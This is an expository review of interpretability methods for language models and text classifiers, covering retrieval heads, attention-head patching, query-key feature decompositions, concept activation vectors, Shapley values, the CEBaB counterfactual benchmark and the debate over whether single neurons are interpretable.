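In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for attention heads that copy information from long texts. They hid a sentence in up to 50,000 tokens of unrelated text and asked the model about it. A head counted as copying a token if, when the model wrote that token, the head attended most to the same token in the hidden sentence. A head's retrieval score is the share of the hidden sentence's tokens that it copied.

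In models from four families, only 3% to 6% of heads scored above 0.1. When Wu and colleagues switched off the 50 highest-scoring heads, every model's result on the test fell below 50 out of 100. Switching off random heads had a much weaker effect. In one case, the hidden sentence recommended eating a sandwich in Dolores Park, but the model without its retrieval heads fluently recommended going to the beach. The heads mattered much less when a model answered directly from what it had learned in training.

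Later studies have repeated the removal test with stricter controls. *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026) switched off 58 heads (5% of the total) in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that processes text and images. Removing heads identified on texts of about 8,000 tokens cut retrieval from texts of over 100,000 tokens to 9.1% and retrieval of images to zero. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) selected heads in Qwen and Gemma models on one set of inputs and tested them on another. Removing these heads did more damage than removing the same number of random heads from the same layers.

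The heads that retrieve information also change from one token to the next. In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) examined LLaMA-3.2-3B, one of the models in Dangal and Shakya's study. On average, about 10 of its 672 heads were copying at each step, but 149 did so at least once. In Llama-3.1-8B, switching off the heads that were copying at each step did more damage than switching off the same number of heads with the highest average scores. This is partly a result of how they defined copying heads, since they selected the heads that attended to the word the model was about to write.

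### How an average hides important heads

These results are compatible with the finding that average attention is a poor guide to behaviour. Suppose that ten heads in LLaMA-3.2-3B increase their attention to a name from 0.1 to 0.9. The average over 672 heads rises by only

10 × 0.8 / 672 ≈ 0.012

The average attention to the name would rise by the same amount whether ten heads each gave it an extra 0.8 or every head gave it an extra 0.012. In the first case, the ten heads now take most of their information from the name, and the model may well copy it. In the second, few if any heads attend strongly to the name, and the output may hardly change. If ten other heads each lost 0.8 in the first case, the average would not change at all.

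Dangal and Shakya also averaged over randomly chosen positions in ordinary text, and at most of these the model had no particular fact to retrieve. They acknowledge that their average hides differences between heads, and they suggest biasing individual heads or layers as a next step. Their results are a good reason to distrust average attention as a measure of importance, but not to dismiss attention in general.

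Averaging one head's behaviour over many texts can also mislead. Luger and colleagues used HeadVis to find a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 with three unrelated functions. It connects the two tokens of a year such as 1776, links the pieces of a long word, and attends from one line break to an earlier one. A description of its average behaviour would fit none of these well.

### A head that decides the answer

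Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, redirected attention in single heads. They asked models multiple-choice questions accompanied by either a neutral sentence or a passage arguing for a wrong answer. They then studied the cases where the passage made the model switch to that answer.

To find the heads responsible, they ran the model on the persuasive prompt but replaced one head's output at a time with its output from the neutral prompt. For most heads, this made almost no difference. In Llama 3, replacing the output of head 24 in layer 17 raised the probability of the correct answer by an average of 47 percentage points. Replacing only its attention weights, and not its value vectors, raised it by 42 points, so most of this head's effect came from where it attended.

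The head seems to copy the label of whichever option it attends to. Sun and colleagues found a pattern in the options' hidden states that controls this choice. Strengthening the pattern for one option made the model more likely to pick it. They traced the pattern to earlier heads that attend to keywords in the persuasive passage. A small trained change to the key vectors of the deciding heads raised accuracy under persuasion by 12 to 41 points across four models, while preserving about 95% of the answers the models had got right without persuasion.

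This differs from Jain and Wallace's finding that a classifier's prediction can stay the same under very different attention weights, because attending to option C instead of B makes this head copy different information. But the experiment covers only multiple-choice questions, so it doesn't show that a few heads affect the output this much when a model writes freely.

### Why a head attends where it does

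Even when attention to a token causes an output, this leaves open why the head attended to that token. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, address this question by breaking attention scores down into pairs of features, the patterns in hidden states that HeadVis also uses. Since a score is the dot product of a query and a key, it becomes a sum over pairs if each hidden state is a sum of features:

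score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ wᵢⱼ + remainder

Here aᵢ is the strength of feature i at the attending token, and bⱼ is the strength of feature j at the token it attends to. The weight wᵢⱼ, which depends on the head's query and key matrices, measures how strongly the two features together raise or lower the attention score. The remainder covers constant terms and anything the features don't capture.

Suppose a model is about to answer a multiple-choice question. The last token has the feature "about to give an answer" with strength 2 and "end of a line" with strength 1. One option has the features "correct answer" with strength 3 and "year" with strength 1.

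| Feature of the last token | Feature of the option | a × b | w | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About to give an answer | Correct answer | 6 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| About to give an answer | Year | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| End of a line | Correct answer | 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| End of a line | Year | 1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

Most of the score of 3.5 comes from the first pair, so the head attends to this option mainly because an earlier part of the model marked it as correct, not because it is a year.

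Kamath and colleagues found a similar mechanism when Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a question about the year World War II ended. To test it, they weakened the "correct answer" feature at the right option and added it to a wrong one, which changed the model's answer. In another case, the model completed a second mention of "Aunt" with "Sally", the name it had read earlier. When the researchers removed the feature "name of an aunt or uncle" from the keys at "Sally" in 3% to 10% of the heads, the model predicted common aunt names instead. They had to change that many heads because others seemed to compensate. When they held the other heads' attention fixed, they needed to change fewer than half as many.

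Unexpectedly, the method also showed that in questions such as whether a banana is yellow, some heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and others did so when they clashed. The model didn't seem to recall the banana's colour first and then compare it with the one in the question. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in these heads' queries shifted their attention and changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

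Luger and colleagues used feature pairs to explain why an induction head attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream" in a poem. This was not ordinary induction, because "gleam" had not appeared before. The main pair matched an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a line break after an "ee" sound, so the head was matching rhymes rather than words.

The method explains a token's score, but the attention weight also depends on the scores of the other tokens. A score of 3 gives a weight of 0.95 if the only other token scores 0, and 0.05 if it scores 6. Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find the features that keep a head from attending elsewhere. The explanation of one example may also miss a general rule. Luger and colleagues describe a year-related head that attends strongly only when the year is between 1000 and 1986. The feature pairs did not show this limit, and they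 discovered it by trying different years.

In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) start with a property the researcher chooses, such as the category of an item in a list, so they don't need separately trained features. They compare queries and keys that match in this property with pairs that don't, keeping everything else the same. The difference shows which directions in the query and key vectors encode the property. In a small artificial network, swapping the relevant parts of two tokens' keys moved all the attention from one token to the other. They also applied the method to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 4B, where it can show how much of an attention score the chosen properties leave unexplained. The method can only find properties that researchers think to test, and it becomes less reliable when a head represents several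 of them in the same few dimensions.

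## Concept activation vectors: explaining a classifier by concepts

Feature pairs can explain why one head attends to one token, but a restaurant owner is more likely to ask whether complaints about the service lower the rating a classifier predicts. The review "We asked twice for water, and our starters came with the main course" is a complaint about the service, although none of its words is negative on its own. A token-level explanation has to divide the score among words such as "asked", "twice" and "came". Even if each score is faithful, the list doesn't express what the words mean together. Combining the scores from many reviews doesn't show the effect of service complaints in general either, because the next complaint may share none of these words.

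The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) makes the similar point that pixel scores for an image can't show whether the concept "woman" affected how likely a classifier was to label a person a doctor. One well-known way to test for such effects is to represent the concept as a direction, called a concept activation vector (CAV), in the space of hidden states.

### From example texts to a direction

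*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced CAVs, with image concepts such as "striped", in a method called TCAV (testing with CAVs). For a text classifier, the steps are:

1. Collect texts that have the concept, such as complaints about service, and texts that don't, such as randomly chosen reviews.
2. Run the classifier on all of them and record a hidden state from one layer for each text. With BERT, this could be the hidden state of the classification token.
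3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of hidden states.
4. Take the vector of length 1 at right angles to the separator's boundary, pointing towards the texts with the concept. This is the CAV, v.
5. For a text with hidden state h, calculate how fast a label's score g rises as h moves in the direction of v. This sensitivity is S = ∇g(h) · v.
6. Repeat step 5 for many texts with that label. The TCAV score is the share of them for which S is above zero.

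Suppose hidden states have only two entries, x and y. Two complaints about service have the hidden states (7, 1) and (−1, 7), and two other reviews have (4, −3) and (−4, 3). The sum 0.6x + 0.8y is 5 for both complaints and 0 for both other reviews, so the line 0.6x + 0.8y = 2.5 runs halfway between the two pairs. The CAV is (0.6, 0.8). The table applies it to four reviews that the classifier labelled negative.

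| Review | Gradient of the "negative" score | Sensitivity S |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.7 |
| B | (1, −0.5) | 0.2 |
| C | (−1, 0.5) | −0.2 |
| D | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 |

The sensitivity is positive for two of the four reviews, so the TCAV score is 0.5. The score uses only the sign of S, so review B counts as much as review A. In practice, researchers repeat the procedure with different random texts and test whether the average score differs from 0.5, the value they would expect if the concept had no consistent effect.

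### Where concept vectors go wrong

Review D illustrates the common mistake of treating an accurate separator as evidence that a concept matters to the label. The separator identifies complaints about service perfectly, so the hidden states clearly encode the concept, but moving along the CAV doesn't change the score. Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, warn that a model can encode many features without using all of them in its decisions. TCAV's gradient step helps with this, but a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change in the hidden state, while the restaurant owner wants to know how the score would change if the service were good.

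A CAV also depends on the texts collected for it. If the complaints are mostly long and the other reviews short, the separator may learn to detect length instead of complaints.

Correlated concepts cause a similar problem. Suppose that a complaint about service shifts the hidden state by (1, 0) and a complaint about noise shifts it by (0, 1). If 80% of the collected service complaints also mention noise, and none of the comparison reviews do, the averages of the two groups differ by (1, 0.8). Scaling this difference to length 1 gives a concept direction of about (0.78, 0.62). A classifier that reacts only to noise, with a gradient of (0, 1), would then have a sensitivity of 0.62 to "service". Choosing comparison reviews that mention noise equally often would remedy this, but it requires knowing about the correlation and finding enough suitable reviews.

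### Shapley values

Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, tried to improve both token and concept explanations by building attention weights into them. For tokens they used Shapley values, which divide a game's payoff among its players. Each token is a player, and a function v gives the payoff for any group of tokens. The Shapley value of token i is

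φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N!] · (v(S with i) − v(S))

where N is the number of tokens, |S| is the size of group S, and the sum runs over every group without i. This equals the average amount that token i adds when the tokens join one by one, taken over all possible orders.

The earlier probabilities for "dull slow film" can serve as payoffs. Suppose that the classifier gives a negative label a probability of 0.50 when no words are left, and let v be the probability minus 0.50. "Dull" adds 0.22 when it comes first, 0.10 after "slow", 0.20 after "film" and 0.28 after both. Its Shapley value is

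⅓ × 0.22 + ⅙ × 0.10 + ⅙ × 0.20 + ⅓ × 0.28 ≈ 0.22

"Slow" gets 0.21 and "film" gets −0.04. Before rounding, the three values add up to 0.38, the difference between 0.88 for the whole text and 0.50 for none of it. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency ranked "dull" and "slow" in opposite orders, but the two words' Shapley values are almost equal.

A text of 15 tokens has 32,768 groups, and each requires a run of the classifier. SHAP therefore estimates the values from a sample of the groups.

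### Attention as the payoff

Eggen and colleagues avoided these runs by calculating the payoff from attention. For every head, they multiplied each attention weight by the gradient of the label's score with respect to that weight, after setting negative gradients to zero. Averaging the results over all heads and layers gives one table M, which takes only a forward and a backward pass. They then tried three payoffs for a group of tokens:

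- the sum of the entries in M from the classification token to the group's tokens;
- the sum of the entries between all pairs of tokens in the group, in both directions;
- the same sum over pairs, but with only the larger of each pair's two entries.

With the classification-token payoff, a token adds the same amount to every group, so its Shapley value is its own entry in M. With the two-way payoff, the formula Eggen and colleagues derive reduces to half the sum of a token's entries to and from all other tokens, apart from small terms for the token's attention to itself.

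They state that no such shortcut exists when only the larger entry counts, so they sampled 100 groups for longer texts. But the larger entry for a pair doesn't depend on the other tokens in the group, so the same shortcut should apply. The sampling also did harm, since comprehensiveness on IMDB reviews was only 0.059 with randomly sampled groups, compared with 0.125 for the exact two-way version.

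Eggen and colleagues tested the methods on BERT models for film reviews (SST and IMDB) and news topics (AG News). They masked the highest-scoring 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens to measure comprehensiveness, and kept only those tokens to measure sufficiency. Higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency are better.

| Method | Compr., SST | Compr., IMDB | Compr., AG News | Suff., SST | Suff., IMDB | Suff., AG News |
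|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.070 | 0.039 | 0.020 | 0.279 | 0.302 | 0.296 |
| Classification token, attention only | 0.134 | 0.133 | 0.087 | 0.221 | 0.237 | 0.208 |
| Classification token, attention × gradient | 0.227 | 0.236 | 0.144 | 0.153 | 0.208 | 0.170 |
| Two-way, attention × gradient | 0.166 | 0.125 | 0.102 | 0.178 | 0.213 | 0.187 |
| SHAP | 0.219 | 0.178 | 0.163 | 0.149 | 0.179 | 0.160 |

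The classification token's attention does better than random scores even without gradients. With gradients, it comes close to SHAP with much less computation, and it beats SHAP on comprehensiveness for IMDB. The comparison probably understates SHAP's performance, because Eggen and colleagues ranked tokens by absolute score. SHAP can give a large negative score to a word that counts against the label, and masking such a word raises the label's probability. The classification-token scores are never negative, so ignoring the sign doesn't affect their ranking.

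The results give little support for combining attention with Shapley values. In the most successful version, the Shapley formula changes nothing, and the score is just attention multiplied by a gradient. Serrano and Smith had already found that the same kind of product ranked hidden states better than attention alone.

### Attention in a concept score

For concepts, Eggen and colleagues calculated a sensitivity for each token i and weighted it by attention:

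Sᵢ = (average attention from the classification token to i) × (∇ᵢg · v)

They averaged Sᵢ over the tokens and, as in TCAV, counted how often the average was above zero. The weighting can change the sign of the average. Two tokens with sensitivities of 0.6 and −0.4 have an average sensitivity of 0.1. If the attention weights from the classification token to these tokens are 0.2 and 0.8, the weighted values are 0.12 and −0.32, and the average becomes −0.10.

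Eggen and colleagues use the weighting because information about a concept spreads across tokens in the deeper layers, making even unrelated tokens sensitive to it. Attention from the classification token becomes more selective over the same layers, so they expected it to pick out the tokens that matter.

Eggen and colleagues tested this only on images, with a transformer that classifies pictures. They computed each CAV from 120 images with a concept and 120 with other concepts. They repeated this 50 times and calculated each score from 200 images of a class, such as zebras or fire engines. In most cases, the concept that fitted the class best, such as "striped" for zebras, had the highest score in the deeper layers. But the scores varied, which they attribute to the instability of CAVs. Dotted regions had positive sensitivity in one picture of a dalmatian and partly negative in another.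 In a picture of a dog sled, the regions showing Siberian huskies had strongly negative sensitivity to the concept "Siberian husky". They suggest that the CAV may have represented something else that was common in the husky pictures.

The new scores differed from ordinary TCAV scores, and Eggen and colleagues acknowledge that neither set can be considered the ground truth. Without a measured effect to compare them with, we can't tell whether attention made the scores more faithful.

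### CEBaB: measuring a concept's effect

A set of restaurant reviews provides such measured effects for text classifiers. In *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) took 2,299 reviews from the booking site OpenTable and paid people to change one aspect of each (food, service, ambiance or noise) while leaving everything else alone. A typical task was to turn a complaint about the service into praise, or to remove any sign of what the service was like. In a simplified example from the paper, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" becomes "Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter", and the rating rises from four stars to five.

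The edits produced a collection of 15,089 texts. Five people labelled each aspect of every text as positive, negative or unknown, and five rated the whole text from one to five stars. For 99% of the edits, the majority agreed that the aspect had changed as intended.

To measure a concept's effect on a classifier, one runs the classifier on both versions and subtracts:

effect = output for the edited review − output for the original review

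Suppose a classifier gives a review probabilities of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.2 for one to five stars, and gives a version of the review with better service 0, 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The effect of the change is the difference, (0, −0.1, −0.1, −0.2, 0.4). An explanation method that predicts (0, 0, −0.1, −0.1, 0.2) gets the direction nearly right but only about half the size. Abraham and colleagues use three measures of error. The cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity, depends only on direction and is 0.04 here. The difference in the vectors' lengths depends only on size and is 0.22. The ordinary distance between the vectors reflects both and is 0.24.

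The next table shows how many stars an aspect adds on average when it changes from negative to positive, in people's ratings and in a BERT classifier's predictions.

| Aspect | People's ratings | BERT's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

The restaurant owner can find an answer in these numbers, but not in a list of tokens. Abraham and colleagues consider the two columns well aligned, and the aspects are in the same order in both. But BERT reacts to service about 45% more strongly than people do. It had only 1,755 reviews to learn from, and restaurants with bad service may often have other faults, so BERT may have learned to treat bad service as a sign of a bad restaurant.

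A single measured effect can be unreliable because people make the same edit differently. In 176 cases, two edits started from the same review with the same goal, and most of these pairs differed by at most one star. But one star is about the size of the average effect of service on people's ratings, so the averages in the table are more reliable than the result for any one review.

### How the explanation methods did

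Abraham and colleagues compared several concept-based methods with a simple baseline. To predict how the classifier's output would change if the service in a review were better, the baseline finds another real review with good service and the same labels for food, ambiance and noise, then compares the classifier's outputs for the two reviews. The baseline beat almost every method. Only two others, S-Learner and INLP, matched the best score on any measure. S-Learner uses a simple model to predict the classifier's output from the four aspect labels, much as LIME does with words. INLP repeatedly fits a linear separator for a concept and removes its direction from the hidden state.

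Across four models and three versions of the rating task, TCAV struggled to predict the direction of effects better than random vectors did. ConceptSHAP, which uses Shapley values to divide the credit for a prediction among concepts, had the same problem.

The test put TCAV at a disadvantage, however. The baseline and S-Learner are given the change the editor made and use predicted labels for all the aspects, while TCAV gets neither. It gives a text the same sensitivity vector for "service" whether the edit turns bad service into good or removes the mention of it. If the sensitivity has the same sign for most texts, TCAV will be right about edits that improve the service and wrong about those that worsen it, which would average out to roughly random performance. The result shows that a CAV predicts the effect of an edit poorly, but it is weaker evidence that the direction itself is meaningless.

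### Better predictions of concept effects

Later methods mostly try to improve the edited review. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) trains a second model to imitate the classifier's output on the edited text. Gat and colleagues object that this requires a new proxy for every classifier. They instead instruct a language model to change one aspect of the review and keep the others fixed, then run the classifier on the result. These rewrites gave strong explanations on CEBaB, in tests with 24 kinds of change and five classifiers.

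Rewriting every text is slow and expensive, so Gat and colleagues also improved the baseline method, which finds a similar real review instead. They used a language model's rewrites to train a network that places reviews close together if they differ only in the chosen aspect. Searching for a match this way is up to 1,000 times faster than rewriting. It outperformed all the other matching methods, including the best one from the original CEBaB study. Averaging over several matches improved every method they tested.

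Gat and colleagues also propose a minimum standard called order-faithfulness. If an explanation ranks service above noise, changing the service must have the larger effect on the classifier. They prove that comparing a text with its counterfactual meets this standard, while a method that only looks for patterns in existing texts can fail because of a hidden common cause. They assume the counterfactuals are right on average, so the proof doesn't guarantee that a particular language model's rewrites are good enough.

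CEBaB is also an easy test, with short reviews and only four concepts. For *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) built three harder data sets, about detecting diseases, screening CVs and predicting workplace violence. They specified which concepts influence which others and had a language model write texts to match. To create a counterfactual, they changed one concept, updated the concepts that depend on it, and generated the text again with the same random choices. In a CV, for example, changing the person's education might also change their work experience. CEBaB's editors changed only the chosen concept.

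Matching again did best overall, this time using hidden states from a model trained on the same data set, but Toker and colleagues report that even the best methods leave substantial room for improvement. They also found that changing demographic concepts such as race hardly affected the predictions of some large models, including GPT-4o, possibly because developers had trained them to ignore such information. The measured effects are exact for these synthetic texts but may differ for real CVs.

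### Concepts without labels

All these methods need someone to name the concepts in advance. A sparse autoencoder looks for them in the model's hidden states instead. It is a network that rewrites a hidden state h as a sum of learned directions:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₘdₘ

There are usually many more directions than entries in h, and training penalises the strengths a, so most strengths are zero for any one text. Suppose the directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The hidden state (3, 4) can be written as 3 times the first plus 4 times the second, with a total strength of 7, or as 5 times the third, with a total strength of 5. The penalty favours the single direction. If that direction is active mainly in complaints about service, a researcher might label it "complaints about service". It can then serve as a CAV, even though nobody collected examples of the concept first.

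*Interpreto* (2025) presents an open-source library that provides both token scores and learned concepts for Hugging Face models. For concepts, the library splits the model at a chosen layer and collects hidden states from a set of texts. It then fits a concept model to these hidden states, labels each concept using the texts in which it occurs, and scores how much the concept contributes to the output. Each stage can introduce errors. For example, the reader sees only a concept's label, which may be wrong even when the contribution score is accurate.

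### Whether single neurons are enough

Sparse autoencoders became popular because single neurons, the hidden units in a transformer's feed-forward network, had seemed impossible to interpret. Anthropic (2023) argued that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding because many respond to unrelated inputs. In a small one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater couldn't guess what it represented. The features a sparse autoencoder learned scored far higher.

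In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread much of this evidence. The essay treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". In the language model Qwen3-32B, preliminary audits suggested that about 90% of poles have one main function and another 7% have two related functions. Many neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things have grown from one idea into neighbouring ones. For example, a neuron that detected the letter sequence "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain that sequence. Cammarata warns that the 90% figure depends on how many weak activations one counts and what one considers a single function, and calls the essay a working hypothesis.

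Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) give firmer measurements in a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a mixture-of-experts model to zero at each step, which raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Short written descriptions of neurons also predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would be active in a passage. But the test was lenient because the comparison was with random text. A description such as "Colorado" could easily separate passages about Colorado from random ones but fail to separate them from passages about Utah.

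inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the removal test on 23 open models with the same limit on the rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, falling from 37.9% to 21.5% in the Gemma 3 family. But the number of neurons needed per token rose, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about 20 times as many as the smallest. An explanation that listed them all would be far too long to read, however clear each neuron was. Sparse autoencoders may offer no advantage here, since Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as autoencoder features do.

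In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, 2026), Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons add to the hidden state as well as what activates them. Each neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B helps the model produce the name "John" both in texts about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in unrelated texts about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Looking only at when a neuron is active, and not at what it adds, is misleading in the same way as looking at attention weights without the value vectors.

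In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This doesn't confirm Cammarata's 90% figure, because a neuron could contribute many concepts overall but only one at a time. Shone and Dunlap also found that changing a fact in the model's output usually required changing many neurons, though most of these represented concepts related to the fact.

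Chris Potts of Stanford, who also worked on CEBaB, considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of an MIT Technology Review report. Two months before the essay, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, still described each neuron's activation as contributing to several features, depending on the context. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an older image classifier, certain combinations of neurons gave more complete and more understandable explanations than single neurons. Cammarata attributes the messy neurons of another old image network to its architecture, so the AlexNet result may not apply to current language models.

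Shone and Dunlap (2026) ran the most relevant test for text classification in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. They used neurons in open models to detect harmful text, without training on labelled examples. The neurons generally did better than keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained for the task. Detection shows that a model encodes a concept, but to establish that a classifier uses it, a researcher would still have to switch the neuron off or edit the text, as CEBaB's editors did, and see whether the label changes.
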